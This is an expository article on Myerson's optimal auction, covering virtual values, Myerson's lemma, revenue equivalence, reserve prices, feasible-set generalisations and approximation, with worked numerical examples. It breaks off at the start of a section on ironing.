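# Myerson's optimal auction, the difficulty of computing it, and simpler near-optimal mechanisms

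## The seller's problem

An optimal auction is a selling procedure that yields the highest expected revenue when the seller does not know how much each buyer would pay. Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) worked out its form for the sale of a single object. The result became a foundation of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work in that field.

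Computer scientists later studied the same auction for sales in which the seller can serve several buyers at once, but only in certain combinations. In some of those sales, no known method can choose the winners in reasonable time once the sale is large. Researchers have also shown that much simpler procedures, such as fixed take-it-or-leave-it prices, often earn a good share of the optimal revenue. The history of why they studied simple prices is less tidy than the usual account, in which the hard computation drove them to it.

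### Buyers with one secret number

In the standard model, a seller has one object and faces several buyers. Each buyer has a value, the most they would pay, which only they know. The seller knows only a probability distribution for each buyer's value, perhaps estimated from past sales. For example, a value "uniform on 0 to 100" is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Buyers care about their value minus what they pay, on average, and can always walk away with nothing and pay nothing. Myerson also let the seller value keeping the object, but setting that value to zero simplifies the arithmetic and changes little.

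A seller might not know a bidder's value for two reasons, which Myerson illustrates with a painting. The bidder may enjoy the picture more or less than others do, or may have noticed that it is an old master. If bidders differ only in taste, learning one bidder's value gives another no reason to revise their own. Economists call this case private values, and it is the one that matters here.

The model also assumes that the values are independent, so that one buyer's value carries no information about another's. This is a strong assumption, and Myerson gave an example in which the seller can collect the full value of the object when it fails. Suppose two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100. Both values are 100 with probability 1/3, both are 10 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder's own value is now a clue to the other's. The seller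 charges the winner the value they report and attaches a side bet to any report of 10. The bidder who makes that report pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. For a bidder whose value really is 10, the bet is worth zero on average, because the other bidder's value is also 10 two times out of three. A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 loses 15 on the bet on average, which cancels the expected gain from the lie. The seller collects 70 on average, which is the expected value of the object to the bidder who values it most, so the bidders make no profit on average. This scheme fails with independent values, because a bidder's own value no longer changes the odds of the bet.

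Each buyer in this model is a single-parameter buyer, meaning that their only private information is one number, their value for being served. University of Edinburgh's *Single-Parameter Domains* (2026) lists several settings that fit, including the sale of identical items to buyers with a constant value per item. The hotel example in *Multi-parameter Mechanism Design and Sequential Posted Pricing* (Chawla, Hartline and colleagues, 2009) does not fit, because each conference visitor has a different value for each room. No equally clean theory of revenue is known for such buyers.

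### The second-price auction

In 1961, Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

The second-price rule makes bidding simple. Suppose the object is worth 80 to you. Your bid determines whether you win, but the price you pay is the highest rival bid. Lowering your bid to 70 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, and then you lose an object you could have bought at a profit. Raising it to 90 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. So bidding 80 is best, whatever the others bid.

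When all buyers bid their values, the object goes to the buyer who values it most. This maximises welfare, the total value of the buyers served. Payments don't affect welfare because they only move money between the buyer and the seller. Hartline (2013) points out in *Optimal Mechanisms* that welfare is special because one mechanism maximises it for every possible set of values, and the seller can run that mechanism without knowing the distributions.

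No single price maximizes revenue for every possible buyer value. If a lone buyer's value is 20, the best price is 20, and if it is 70, the best price is 70. The seller has to set the price before learning the value. The seller can instead use the distributions of buyers' values to find the highest average revenue.

### Why a seller refuses low offers

With one bidder, the second-price auction is a disaster for the seller. There is no second bid, so the price is zero.

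Suppose the seller names a price p to a buyer whose value is uniform on 0 to 100. The buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so expected revenue is p(100 − p)/100. Prices of 40 and 60 each bring in 24 on average. Expected revenue is highest at a price of 50, which the buyer accepts half the time, for an average of 25. Myerson proved that no other selling procedure has higher expected revenue here.

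The refusal is wasteful because half the time the object stays with a seller who has no use for it, although the buyer would have paid something. Average welfare is 37.5, compared with 50 if the buyer always got the object. But a seller who never refused could collect nothing, since a buyer sure to get the object has no reason to report more than a tiny value. The seller's gain also depends on sticking to the refusal. If buyers expect the price to drop to 30 after they decline, fewer will accept 50.

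Refusing low bids also raises revenue when bidders compete. Hartline gives an example with two bidders whose values are uniform on 0 to 1. A second-price auction without a reserve price earns 1/3 on average. Adding a reserve price of 1/2, below which the seller will not sell, raises this to 5/12. A quarter of the time, both bids are below 1/2 and the seller earns nothing, but when exactly one bid is above 1/2, the winner pays 1/2 instead of the lower losing bid.

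### Why it is enough to ask buyers for their values

Setting a reserve price is one of endless ways to modify an auction. The seller could also run several rounds, charge entry fees, or start at a high price and lower it until someone accepts. To prove that an auction is the best, a theorist has to compare it with every alternative, including those nobody has invented yet.

The revelation principle makes that comparison manageable by narrowing the search to truthful direct mechanisms. In a direct mechanism, buyers only report their values, and fixed rules then determine who is served and what each buyer pays. The mechanism is truthful if no buyer gains by misreporting. For any auction and any equilibrium of it (a situation in which no buyer can gain by changing only their own strategy), there is a truthful direct mechanism with the same outcomes and payments.

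The proof is short, and an example shows most of it. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on 0 to 100 and compete in a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Vickrey's analysis implies that in equilibrium each bids half their value. Now suppose the bidders instead report their values, and the seller enters half of each report as a bid. A bidder with value 80 who reports 80 gets a bid of 40, which is what they would have bid themselves. Reporting 60 would produce a bid of 30, which was no better than 40 in the original auction. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, with the same winner and payment as before. The same argument works for any auction if the seller applies the bidders' equilibrium strategies for them.

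The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several researchers, including Myerson, then independently extended it to a weaker sense of truthfulness. In the strong sense, called truthful in dominant strategies, honesty is a buyer's best choice whatever the others do, as in the second-price auction. In the weaker, Bayesian sense, honesty only has to be best on average over the others' values, provided that they are honest too. More mechanisms are truthful in the weaker sense, so a seller might hope to earn more by considering them all. Myerson searched this wider class, and for private values the auction he found is also truthful in the strong sense.

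The revelation principle guarantees that one equilibrium of the direct mechanism reproduces the original outcome, but other equilibria may be worse for the seller. For example, Myerson's auction with side bets has a second, worse equilibrium in which both bidders always claim the low value.

### Two unequal buyers

A seller has one object and two potential buyers. Buyer A's value is uniform on 0 to 100, and buyer B's is independently uniform on 0 to 200. This is about the simplest case in which the difference between the buyers matters, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

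In a plain second-price auction, the price is the lower of the two values. Half the time B's value is above 100, so B wins and pays A's value, which averages 50. The other half of the time B's value is uniform on 0 to 100, like A's, and the lower of two such values averages 33.33. Expected revenue is the average of 50 and 33.33, or 41.67.

That number can be improved. B's value is above 100 half the time, yet B never pays more than 100, because A's bid sets the price. A reserve price would help, but it is not obvious whether both buyers should face the same one, or whether the higher bidder should always win. Vickrey had already studied two bidders whose values are drawn from different uniform ranges. He found that a falling-price auction may give the object to the bidder who values it less, and that a complete mathematical treatment was out of reach.

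Myerson's 1981 paper derives the revenue-maximizing auction for one object when buyers' values are independent. The distributions can differ between buyers, but each must be continuous with positive density across a finite range. The auction converts each bid into a virtual value, which is the bid adjusted to reflect what selling to that buyer contributes to revenue. The buyer with the highest virtual value gets the object if that virtual value is at least what the object is worth to the seller.

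### Serving several buyers at once

The method also applies to sales of more than one object. Chawla and colleagues state it for a seller who can serve only certain groups of buyers together, called feasible sets. The seller serves the feasible set with the highest total virtual value. With one object, the feasible sets are the single buyers and the empty group. With k identical units and buyers who want one each, they are all groups of at most k buyers. For an airline selling bundles of flight legs, a group is feasible if no leg needs more seats than the plane has.

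Matchings are another case. Suppose each customer of a tutoring agency wants one particular tutor in one particular room, and the agency can use each tutor and each room only once. Each feasible set of customers then corresponds to a pairing of some tutors with some rooms. In all these examples, removing a buyer from a feasible set leaves a feasible set, a property called downward-closed. The condition is mild, but a coach tour that runs only with ten or more passengers would violate it.

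Some downward-closed families, called matroids, are easy to work with. A downward-closed family is a matroid if, whenever one feasible set is larger than another, some buyer in the larger set can join the smaller one and keep it feasible. For example, the sets of at most k buyers form a matroid. If one feasible set has three buyers and another has two, then k is at least three, so the smaller set has room for one more.

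When buyers want bundles of flights, the sets of buyers the seller can serve together generally do not form a matroid. Suppose there is one seat left from Chicago to New York and one from New York to London. Buyer 1 wants to fly all the way, buyer 2 wants only the first leg, and buyer 3 only the second. The seller can serve buyers 2 and 3 together or buyer 1 alone. In a matroid, at least one member of the larger set could be added to the smaller one, but neither buyer 2 nor buyer 3 can be served alongside buyer 1.

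This matters when the seller picks winners greedily, taking the buyer with the highest number first and adding the next whenever there is room. Greedy selection always produces the highest total in a matroid, but it can fall far short on the two flights. If buyer 1 is worth 100 and the others 90 each, the greedy choice is buyer 1 for a total of 100, while the best choice is the other two for 180.

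### Hard problems and near-optimal answers

When the greedy method fails, the seller can still try every feasible set and keep the best, but there may be too many to check. Thirty buyers form about a billion groups, which a computer checking a billion groups per second gets through in about a second. Sixty buyers would take the same machine more than 36 years.

Computer scientists consider a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Checking every group of buyers does not qualify, because each extra buyer doubles the work. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling, routing and packing problems. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any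 NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case as the input grows, so a particular sale may still be easy to solve, and a small one always is.

Auctioneers face computational difficulties in practice. Hartline (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Approximation*, contrasts the sale of a painting, where finding the winner and the payment seems easy, with the US government's sales of mobile-phone spectrum, where many licences are worth more in combination. Myerson's 1981 auction avoids these difficulties because it sells only one object. He described the computations it needs as "straightforward one-dimensional problems".

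When the optimal auction is out of reach or too unwieldy to use, the seller can look for one that provably comes close. The usual measure is the fraction of the optimum, meaning the auction's expected revenue divided by that of Myerson's auction. In the one-buyer example, a price of 40 earns 24 and the best price earns 25, so the fraction is 0.96. A theorem that guarantees 1/2 covers every case within its assumptions, including the worst, and the same mechanism may do far better on an ordinary case. (Many papers state this guarantee as its reciprocal, a factor of 2.) *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2014) argues that this comparison makes the optimal auction useful as a benchmark for simpler designs, even where nobody would run it. If a simple auction gets close, the extra complexity adds little revenue, but if every simple auction falls far short, the complexity is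 necessary to get near the optimum.

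## How truthful bidding turns revenue into virtual value

An auction must specify who wins and what everyone pays. Myerson showed that in a truthful mechanism, the rule for choosing winners almost completely determines the payments. Average revenue then depends only on who wins, and the virtual value measures each winner's contribution to it.

Take one buyer and hold the other buyers' reports fixed. The buyer "wins" if the seller serves them, whether alone or with others. Let x(v) be the chance that the buyer wins after reporting v, and let p(v) be their average payment. In most auctions x(v) is either 0 or 1, but it can fall in between if the seller draws lots. An honest buyer with value v makes an average profit of u(v) = v·x(v) − p(v).

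### Why a higher value must win at least as often

Suppose the buyer's value is 80 and they consider reporting 60. Honesty is at least as good for them only if

80·x(80) − p(80) ≥ 80·x(60) − p(60).

A buyer with value 60 could also pretend to have a value of 80. Honesty is at least as good for that buyer only if

60·x(60) − p(60) ≥ 60·x(80) − p(80).

Rearranging the two inequalities gives a lower and an upper limit on the extra payment for reporting 80 instead of 60:

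60·(x(80) − x(60)) ≤ p(80) − p(60) ≤ 80·(x(80) − x(60)).

If x(80) were smaller than x(60), the bracket would be negative. Then 80 times the bracket would be less than 60 times the bracket, and no payment could fit between the limits. So x(80) must be at least x(60). The same argument works for any value v and any lower value s:

s·(x(v) − x(s)) ≤ p(v) − p(s) ≤ v·(x(v) − x(s)).

In other words, every truthful mechanism has a monotone allocation rule, under which raising a report never lowers the buyer's chance of winning.

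For example, suppose a seller wants to help poorer buyers by serving those who report 60 but not those who report 80. No payments can make buyers report truthfully under this rule. A buyer with value 60 will pay at most 60 more for winning than for losing, so a buyer with value 80 gains at least 20 by reporting 60.

### How the chance of winning fixes the payment

A buyer with value 80 who reports 60 gets the same deal as an honest buyer with value 60, except that winning is worth 20 more to them. So u(80) is at least u(60) + 20·x(60). By the same reasoning in reverse, u(60) is at least u(80) − 20·x(80). The buyer's profit therefore rises by between 20·x(60) and 20·x(80) as their value goes from 60 to 80.

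Suppose the chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over this stretch. Then profit rises by somewhere between 12 and 16. To narrow the range, split the stretch into twenty steps of 1 and apply the same limits to each step. When the twenty pairs of limits are added up, they differ by only 0.2 in total, instead of 4. As the steps get smaller the difference shrinks to nothing, and the rise in profit equals the area under the graph of x between 60 and 80. Starting from a value of zero,

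u(v) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

Since u(v) = v·x(v) − p(v), the payment must be

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz + p(0).

The seller can choose only p(0), the payment of a buyer with no value for the object. It is normally zero, because that buyer would not take part if it were positive, and a seller who wants revenue has no reason to make it negative. Economists usually call the whole result, monotone allocation plus this payment formula, Myerson's lemma. It also holds for Bayesian truthfulness, with x and p averaged over the other buyers' values.

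The formula is easier to read as a graph, with the bidder's report on the horizontal axis and the chance of winning on the vertical axis. The quantity v·x(v) is a rectangle of width v and height x(v). The part below the curve is the bidder's profit, and the part above it is the payment. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, work through a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on 0 to 100. A bidder with value 80 wins with probability 0.8, so the rectangle has an area of 64. The curve is a straight line that cuts the rectangle in half, so the bidder's payment and profit are each 32 on average.

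When service is all or nothing, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold t. A winner with value v has a profit of v − t, so the payment is t, the lowest report that would still have won. In a second-price auction, t is the highest rival bid. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) applies the lemma in this form to the fees that users bid to get their transactions confirmed.

The same payment formula applies to lotteries. Suppose a buyer wins half the time if they report between 40 and 60, and always if they report more than 60. A buyer with value 50 then pays 20 on average, and a buyer with value 70 pays 50. The seller could get the same result by tossing a coin to choose a take-it-or-leave-it price of 40 or 60. Hartline shows that any monotone allocation rule is equivalent to a random price of this kind. The buyer's report has no effect on the price, so reporting the true value is best.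 This proves the other direction of the lemma, that any monotone rule with these payments is truthful.

The distribution of values doesn't appear in the payment formula. Myerson pointed out that buyers in his auction therefore have no reason to lie even if the seller has misjudged how much they are likely to pay, though the seller would then earn less than possible.

Many textbook proofs of the lemma have a gap. They use the slope of the allocation rule, as Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) does, and then integrate by parts. But when the chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1, the slope is zero on both sides of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump. *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited* (Apt and Heering, 2022) gives an example with a jump at 1/2, where this method produces a payment of 0 instead of 1/2, and proves the lemma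 for every monotone rule. Myerson's own argument avoids the problem because it adds up small changes in profit and never uses the slope. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs in economics and computation, now includes a computer-checked proof of his optimal auction.

### From payments to virtual values

The seller doesn't know the buyer's value, so we next average the payment over all the values the buyer might have. Let F(v) be the probability that the value is at most v, and let f(v) be the density, the probability per unit of value near v.

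The average payment is the average of v·x(v) minus the buyer's average profit. Calculating the average profit directly means finding the area under the curve up to v for every possible v, and then averaging all those areas. It is easier to cut the area into thin vertical strips. A buyer collects the strip at z, which has area x(z) dz, whenever their value is above z. That happens with probability 1 − F(z). So the average profit is

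∫ x(z)·(1 − F(z)) dz.

Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) illustrates the same change in the order of integration with a triangle, which one can add up by rows or by columns. Subtracting the average profit from the average of v·x(v) gives

average payment = ∫ x(v)·[v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)]·f(v) dv.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, φ(v). The average payment is therefore the average of φ(v)·x(v), which is the buyer's virtual value counted only when they win.

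We can check this with the one-buyer example, where the value is uniform on 0 to 100. Here F(v) = v/100 and f(v) = 1/100, so (1 − F(v))/f(v) = 100 − v and φ(v) = 2v − 100. At a price of 50, the buyer wins when their value is between 50 and 100, which happens half the time. The average virtual value over that range is 50, so revenue is 25. At a price of 40, the buyer wins 60% of the time and the average virtual value when they win is 40, so revenue is 24. Both figures match the direct calculation, price times probability of sale.

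Revenue equals virtual value only on average. At a price of 50, a buyer with value 55 has a virtual value of 10 and a buyer with value 95 has a virtual value of 90, but each pays 50.

With several buyers, the seller also averages over the other buyers' values, then adds up the results for all buyers. Expected revenue therefore equals expected virtual surplus, which is the expected sum of the winners' virtual values.

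The role of independence depends on the type of truthfulness. If a mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies, the payment formula holds for each fixed set of rival reports, even when buyers' values are related. But the averaging step uses one distribution F for each buyer, and with related values F would change with the rivals' reports. Under Bayesian truthfulness, the payment formula itself needs independence, because a buyer's expected payment for a given report must not depend on the buyer's true value. Myerson's side bets work by breaking that condition, since on average they cost money only to a bidder who lies.

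### Why the virtual value is lower than the value

The term (1 − F(v))/f(v) is the amount the seller gives up on buyers with higher values by serving a buyer with value v. Suppose a shop has 100 customers, whose values are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, and it must charge everyone the same price. At a price of 80, it sells to 21 customers. To also sell to the customer with value 79, it must lower the price to 79. The new customer pays 79, but the other 21 now pay 1 less each. Revenue therefore rises by only 58, which equals 2·79 − 100, the virtual value of 79.

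Now suppose the price is 41 and the shop considers cutting it to 40 so that the customer with value 40 will buy. It would gain 40 from that customer and lose 1 on each of the 60 others. Revenue would fall by 20, so that customer's virtual value is −20. A negative virtual value means that the seller would lose more by lowering the price for others than the added buyer would pay.

The virtual values of customers 51 to 100 add up to 2,550, which is also the shop's revenue when it charges those 50 customers 51 each.

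With a single buyer of unknown value, the "other customers" are the higher values the same buyer might have had. In the general version, given in lecture slides from the University of Tokyo (2023), the seller must cut the price by 1/f(p) to win one more buyer at price p, and everyone who was already buying, a share 1 − F(p), gets the cut too. If few buyers have values near p, the density f(p) is low and the seller needs a big price cut to reach the next one. At the top of the range, there is nobody above to receive a discount, so the virtual value equals the value.

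A buyer's virtual value depends on how high the buyer's value could have been, as well as on the value itself. For the two unequal buyers, A and B, whose values run up to 100 and 200, the virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200. If both report 90, A's virtual value is 80 and B's is −20, because selling to B at a low price would give up a lot of revenue in the cases where B's value is high.

### Virtual value as marginal revenue

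In 1989, Bulow and Roberts thought most economists found the theory of optimal auctions difficult and unrelated to ordinary price theory. They showed that the seller's problem is nearly the same as that of a monopolist who can charge different prices in separate markets, like a cinema with student and adult tickets. Each bidder corresponds to a market, and the probability that the bidder's value is above a given price corresponds to the share of customers in that market who would pay that price. The bidder's virtual value corresponds to marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit.

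The comparison is easiest to see with a revenue curve. Instead of choosing a price, let the seller choose the probability q of making a sale. The price that the buyer accepts with probability q is F⁻¹(1 − q), the value that the buyer exceeds with probability q. Expected revenue is therefore

R(q) = q·F⁻¹(1 − q).

If a buyer's value is uniform on 0 to 100, selling with probability q requires a price of 100·(1 − q), so expected revenue is R(q) = 100·q·(1 − q). Revenue is zero at q = 0, peaks at 25 when q = 1/2, and returns to zero at q = 1, where the price must be zero. The slope of this curve is 100·(1 − 2q). A buyer with value v is just willing to buy when q = 1 − v/100, and substituting this into the slope gives the virtual value, 2v − 100.

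The same thing happens with any distribution that has a density. To raise the probability of a sale by a small amount d, the seller has to cut the price by d/f(v). The seller gains v·d from the extra sales and loses q·d/f(v) on the sales that would have happened anyway. The slope of the revenue curve is therefore v − q/f(v), and since q = 1 − F(v), this is φ(v). (Brown University's *Posted-Price Mechanisms* gives the calculus in full.)

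With the exponential distribution, most values are low, a few are very high, and there is no maximum. If the average value is 50, the probability that a value is above v is 1 − F(v) = e^(−v/50), and the density is f(v) = e^(−v/50)/50. Dividing the first by the second gives 50, so φ(v) = v − 50. The discount is the same for every value, whereas with the uniform distribution it gets smaller as the value rises, because fewer possible values remain above it. Myerson's 1981 paper assumed that values have a maximum, but the identity holds here too, because the average value is finite.

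The best price for one such buyer is 50, where the virtual value is zero. The buyer accepts with probability 0.37, so expected revenue is about 18.4. The uniform buyer has the same average value and best price, but expected revenue from that buyer is 25.

For both distributions, the slope of the revenue curve falls steadily as q rises, so the virtual value never falls as the value rises. Distributions with this property are called regular. For other distributions, the virtual value may fall over some range of values, and the seller has to average it over that range, which is called ironing.

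Bulow and Roberts note that the comparison with a monopolist fails if buyers can resell, because a resale after an auction is a negotiation between two people, whereas a resale market with many customers would be competitive.

### Why different auctions can earn the same

Because expected revenue depends on who wins, two auctions bring in the same expected revenue if they always choose the same winner and the lowest-value buyers make the same profit in both. Myerson proved this as a corollary, now known as the revenue equivalence theorem.

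Suppose two bidders have values uniform on 0 to 100. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 80 wins with probability 0.8 and pays 40 on average when they win. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, the same bidder bids 40. In an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid, win or lose, the bidder bids 32. Counting both wins and losses, this bidder pays 32 on average in all three auctions. The bidder with the higher value always wins, the higher value averages 66.67, and the virtual value of 66.67 is 33.33, so each auction earns 33.33 on average. The last two auctions aren't truthful, but by the revelation principle the identity still applies to them.

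The condition about the lowest-value buyers matters in another example from Bulow and Roberts, where one bidder's value is uniform on 0 to 10 and the other's on 10 to 30. In an ordinary ascending auction, the stronger bidder always wins and pays 5 on average, the point at which the weaker bidder drops out. But the stronger bidder's virtual value is 2v − 30, which averages 10. The difference of 5 is the profit the stronger bidder would make even with the lowest possible value of 10, since they would still pay only 5 on average. A minimum bid of 10 removes that profit and raises revenue to 10 without changing the winner. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) notes that, in general, the identity needs an added constant when a bid of zero does not lead to a payment of zero.

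First-price and second-price auctions can earn different amounts when bidders' values come from different distributions. The bidder with the highest value always wins a second-price auction, but a bidder with a lower value sometimes wins a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. According to Bulow and Roberts, the first-price auction earns more if, in those cases, the winner has higher marginal revenue on average than the bidder with the highest value.

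Revenue equivalence can also fail when buyers aren't described by one number, or when they have budgets or dislike risk. In *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions*, Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2018) find that, for such buyers, choosing winners by marginal revenue is not always optimal. In one example, a seller has a car to paint red or blue, and each buyer has a separate value for each colour. If all the values are drawn independently from one distribution that meets a mild condition, a second-price auction with a suitable minimum price, in which the winner picks the colour, earns at least 1/4 of the optimum.

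### An identity for every truthful mechanism

The derivation assumes only that buyers report honestly, that their values are independent, and that buyers with nothing to gain pay nothing. Under these assumptions, any truthful mechanism earns the expected virtual surplus of the buyers it serves, even if it is badly designed. Bulow and Roberts stress that the result holds "regardless of whether such a mechanism is optimal".

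The plain second-price auction between buyers A and B is one such mechanism. Its average revenue, calculated directly from the payments, is 41.67, and averaging the winner's virtual value gives the same number. Half the time, B's value is above 100, and B wins with an average virtual value of 100. The other half of the time, both values are uniform on 0 to 100, each buyer is equally likely to win, and the winner's value averages 66.67. The winner's virtual value then averages 33.33 if A wins and −66.67 if B wins, or −16.67 overall. The average of 100 and −16.67 is 41.67. The auction performs poorly because it often sells to B when B's virtual value is negative.

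Now suppose that, instead of holding an auction, the seller offers the object to B for 100 and, if B refuses, to A for 50. B accepts half the time, which brings in 50 on average. A gets an offer half the time and accepts half of those offers, which brings in another 12.5, for a total of 62.5. B's virtual value averages 100 when B buys, and A's averages 50 when A buys, so the expected virtual value of the buyer is 100·1/2 + 50·1/4, also 62.5. Neither buyer can change the price they face, so this procedure is truthful in dominant strategies, and it earns 50% more than the second-price auction.

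The derivation also works when there is more than one object. Limits on which buyers the seller can serve together affect each buyer's chance of winning, but they don't change the payment formula or the averaging. If a seller of airline seats serves buyers 2 and 3 on separate flights, the sales count toward expected revenue as the sum of the two buyers' virtual values. So we can compare any two truthful mechanisms, whether for a painting or a network of flights, by comparing only the virtual values of the buyers they serve.

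## Who wins and what they pay in Myerson's auction

A truthful mechanism earns, on average, the virtual surplus of the buyers it serves, so a seller who wants the most revenue should make that sum as large as possible. Myerson's auction does this separately for every combination of reports. For any family of feasible sets, it has three steps:

1. Each buyer reports a value, and the seller converts it into a virtual value using that buyer's distribution.
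2. The seller serves the feasible set whose virtual values have the highest sum. If no set has a positive sum, the seller serves nobody.
3. Each winner pays the lowest report that would still have won, given the others' reports. Losers pay nothing.

In the example of the two flights with one seat left on each, buyer 1 wants both legs and has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 300. Buyers 2 and 3 each want a different leg, and their values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. If the three buyers report 200, 80 and 90, their virtual values are 100, 60 and 80. The seller serves buyers 2 and 3, whose virtual values total 140, even though buyer 1's value of 200 exceeds their combined value of 170.

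Buyer 2 needs a virtual value of 20 for the pair's combined virtual value to equal buyer 1's. A report of 60 gives that value, so buyer 2 pays 60. Similarly, buyer 3 needs a virtual value of 40, which takes a report of 70, so buyer 3 pays 70.

Hartline describes these payments as the harm each winner does to the others, measured in virtual values. Without buyer 2, the others' highest possible total is 100, from buyer 1. With buyer 2, their total is only 80, from buyer 3. The difference is 20, so buyer 2 pays 60, the value that corresponds to a virtual value of 20. Computing all the payments this way requires finding the best feasible set again for each winner, with that winner left out, which is easy with three buyers but can be very slow with many.

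A buyer with a negative virtual value never wins, because the seller can drop that buyer and keep the rest. Each buyer therefore has a personal reserve price, the value at which their virtual value reaches zero. If keeping the object is worth 20 to the seller, the reserve for a buyer whose value is uniform on 0 to 100 rises from 50 to 60. The coach tour that needs ten passengers is an exception, because the seller might accept a tenth passenger with a slightly negative virtual value so that the other nine can travel.

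### Why no other mechanism earns more

For any reports from the buyers, the seller picks a feasible set with the highest virtual surplus. So no other truthful mechanism can have a higher average virtual surplus, which equals average revenue. This holds even against mechanisms that use lotteries or are truthful only in the Bayesian sense. By the revelation principle, it also holds against every equilibrium of every other auction.

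This only helps the seller if Myerson's auction is itself truthful, which requires a monotone allocation rule. To check this, hold the other buyers' reports fixed and consider one buyer with value v. Let C be the most virtual value the seller can collect from the others while serving this buyer too, and let D be the most the seller can collect without this buyer. The seller serves the buyer when

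φ(v) + C ≥ D.

Neither C nor D depends on the buyer's own report. If φ never falls as v rises, then a buyer who wins with one report also wins with any higher one. The buyer therefore has a threshold report for winning, and step 3 charges exactly that threshold. By Myerson's lemma, reporting truthfully is then optimal whatever the others report, so the auction is truthful in dominant strategies.

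The proof uses regularity only to show that the rule is monotone. Without regularity, the highest virtual surplus is still an upper bound on revenue, but the rule that achieves it may not be monotone, and then no payments can make it truthful.

### The auction for buyers A and B

For buyers A and B, the virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 200, so their reserve prices are 50 and 100. If both report values above their reserve prices, A wins when A's report is higher than B's report minus 50.

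Suppose A reports 80 and B reports 120. Their virtual values are 60 and 40, so A wins, although B values the object more. A pays 70, the report at which A's virtual value would also be 40.

To find the expected revenue, we average the winner's virtual value. A's virtual value is uniform on −100 to 100 and B's is uniform on −200 to 200.

| B's virtual value | A's virtual value | Probability | Winner's average virtual value | Contribution to revenue |
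|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | Any | 1/4 | 150 | 37.50 |
| 0 to 100 | Below 0 | 1/8 | 50 | 6.25 |
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 1/8 | 66.67 | 8.33 |
| Below 0 | 0 to 100 | 1/4 | 50 | 12.50 |
| Below 0 | Below 0 | 1/4 | No sale | 0 |

The total is 64.58. Averaging the actual payments gives the same answer: B pays about 47.9 on average and A about 16.7.

Most of the gain from Myerson's auction over the plain second-price auction, which earns 41.67, comes from the reserve prices. The best single reserve for both buyers is 75, which raises revenue to 55.73. Separate reserves of 50 for A and 100 for B, with the object sold to the highest bidder who meets their own reserve, raise it to 62.5. The seller earns the same amount by offering the object to B for 100 and then, if B refuses, to A for 50. Choosing the winner by virtual value instead of by value adds only another 2.08.

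The head start raises revenue because it makes B pay more when B's value is high. If A's value is 80 and B's is 180, B pays 80 in a second-price auction but 130 in Myerson's, since B has to match A's virtual value of 60. Myerson explains that the head start discourages the stronger bidder from understating a high value. But the auction is inefficient, because one time in four nobody gets the object, and one time in eight it goes to A although B values it more.

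The handicap can let a buyer win even if their value is never the higher one. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, one bidder's value is uniform on 0 to 10 and the other's is uniform on 10 to 30. The weaker bidder wins about 19% of the time. If they report 8 and 17, the weaker bidder wins and pays 7. Myerson's auction earns 12.08 on average, compared with 11.25 for an ordinary auction with the best minimum bid, 15.

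Bulow and Roberts also note that a buyer can be worse off when the distribution of their value improves. A buyer with value 90 clears the reserve if the seller believes their value is uniform on 0 to 100, but not if the seller believes it is uniform on 0 to 200. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, point out that selling to a lower bidder raises concerns about fairness and transparency, and that privacy rules may stop a seller from using data on individual bidders. Myerson's result also assumes that buyers cannot resell. After A buys the object for 70, B would pay A up to 120 for it, and a bidder who expects such a deal may not bid their true value in the auction.

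### Identical bidders and one reserve price

If all bidders' values have the same regular distribution, and the virtual value rises strictly with the value, then the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. Myerson's auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve, and the winner pays the higher of the second-highest bid and the reserve. A first-price auction with a suitable reserve earns the same expected revenue, by revenue equivalence. With k identical units, the k highest bidders above the reserve win, and each pays the higher of the reserve and the (k+1)th-highest bid.

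The best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders. Hartline explains that the reserve affects the price only when every rival bids below it, and then the seller is in the same position as with a single buyer. For values uniform on 0 to 100, the best reserve is always 50.

The reserve adds less revenue as the number of bidders grows. It raises revenue from 33.33 to 41.67 with two bidders and from 66.67 to 67.19 with five. With ten, it adds less than 0.01 to revenue of 81.82, because there are almost always two bids above 50.

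Tang and Wang show that reserve prices can still matter a lot in large auctions if some of the bidders may not take part. Suppose each of ten potential bidders has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 and a one in ten chance of showing up. Often just one arrives, and without a reserve that bidder pays nothing. A reserve of 50 more than doubles expected revenue, from 10.1 to 21.6.

### Ironing

Many distributions aren't regular. Suppose a buyer's value is 10 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.1, and 2 with probability 0.8, perhaps because a few collectors want the object badly but most people have little interest in it.

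There is no density here, but the virtual value is still the slope of the revenue curve, so we can calculate it from the possible prices:

| Price | Probability of a sale | Expected revenue | Change in revenue ÷ change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
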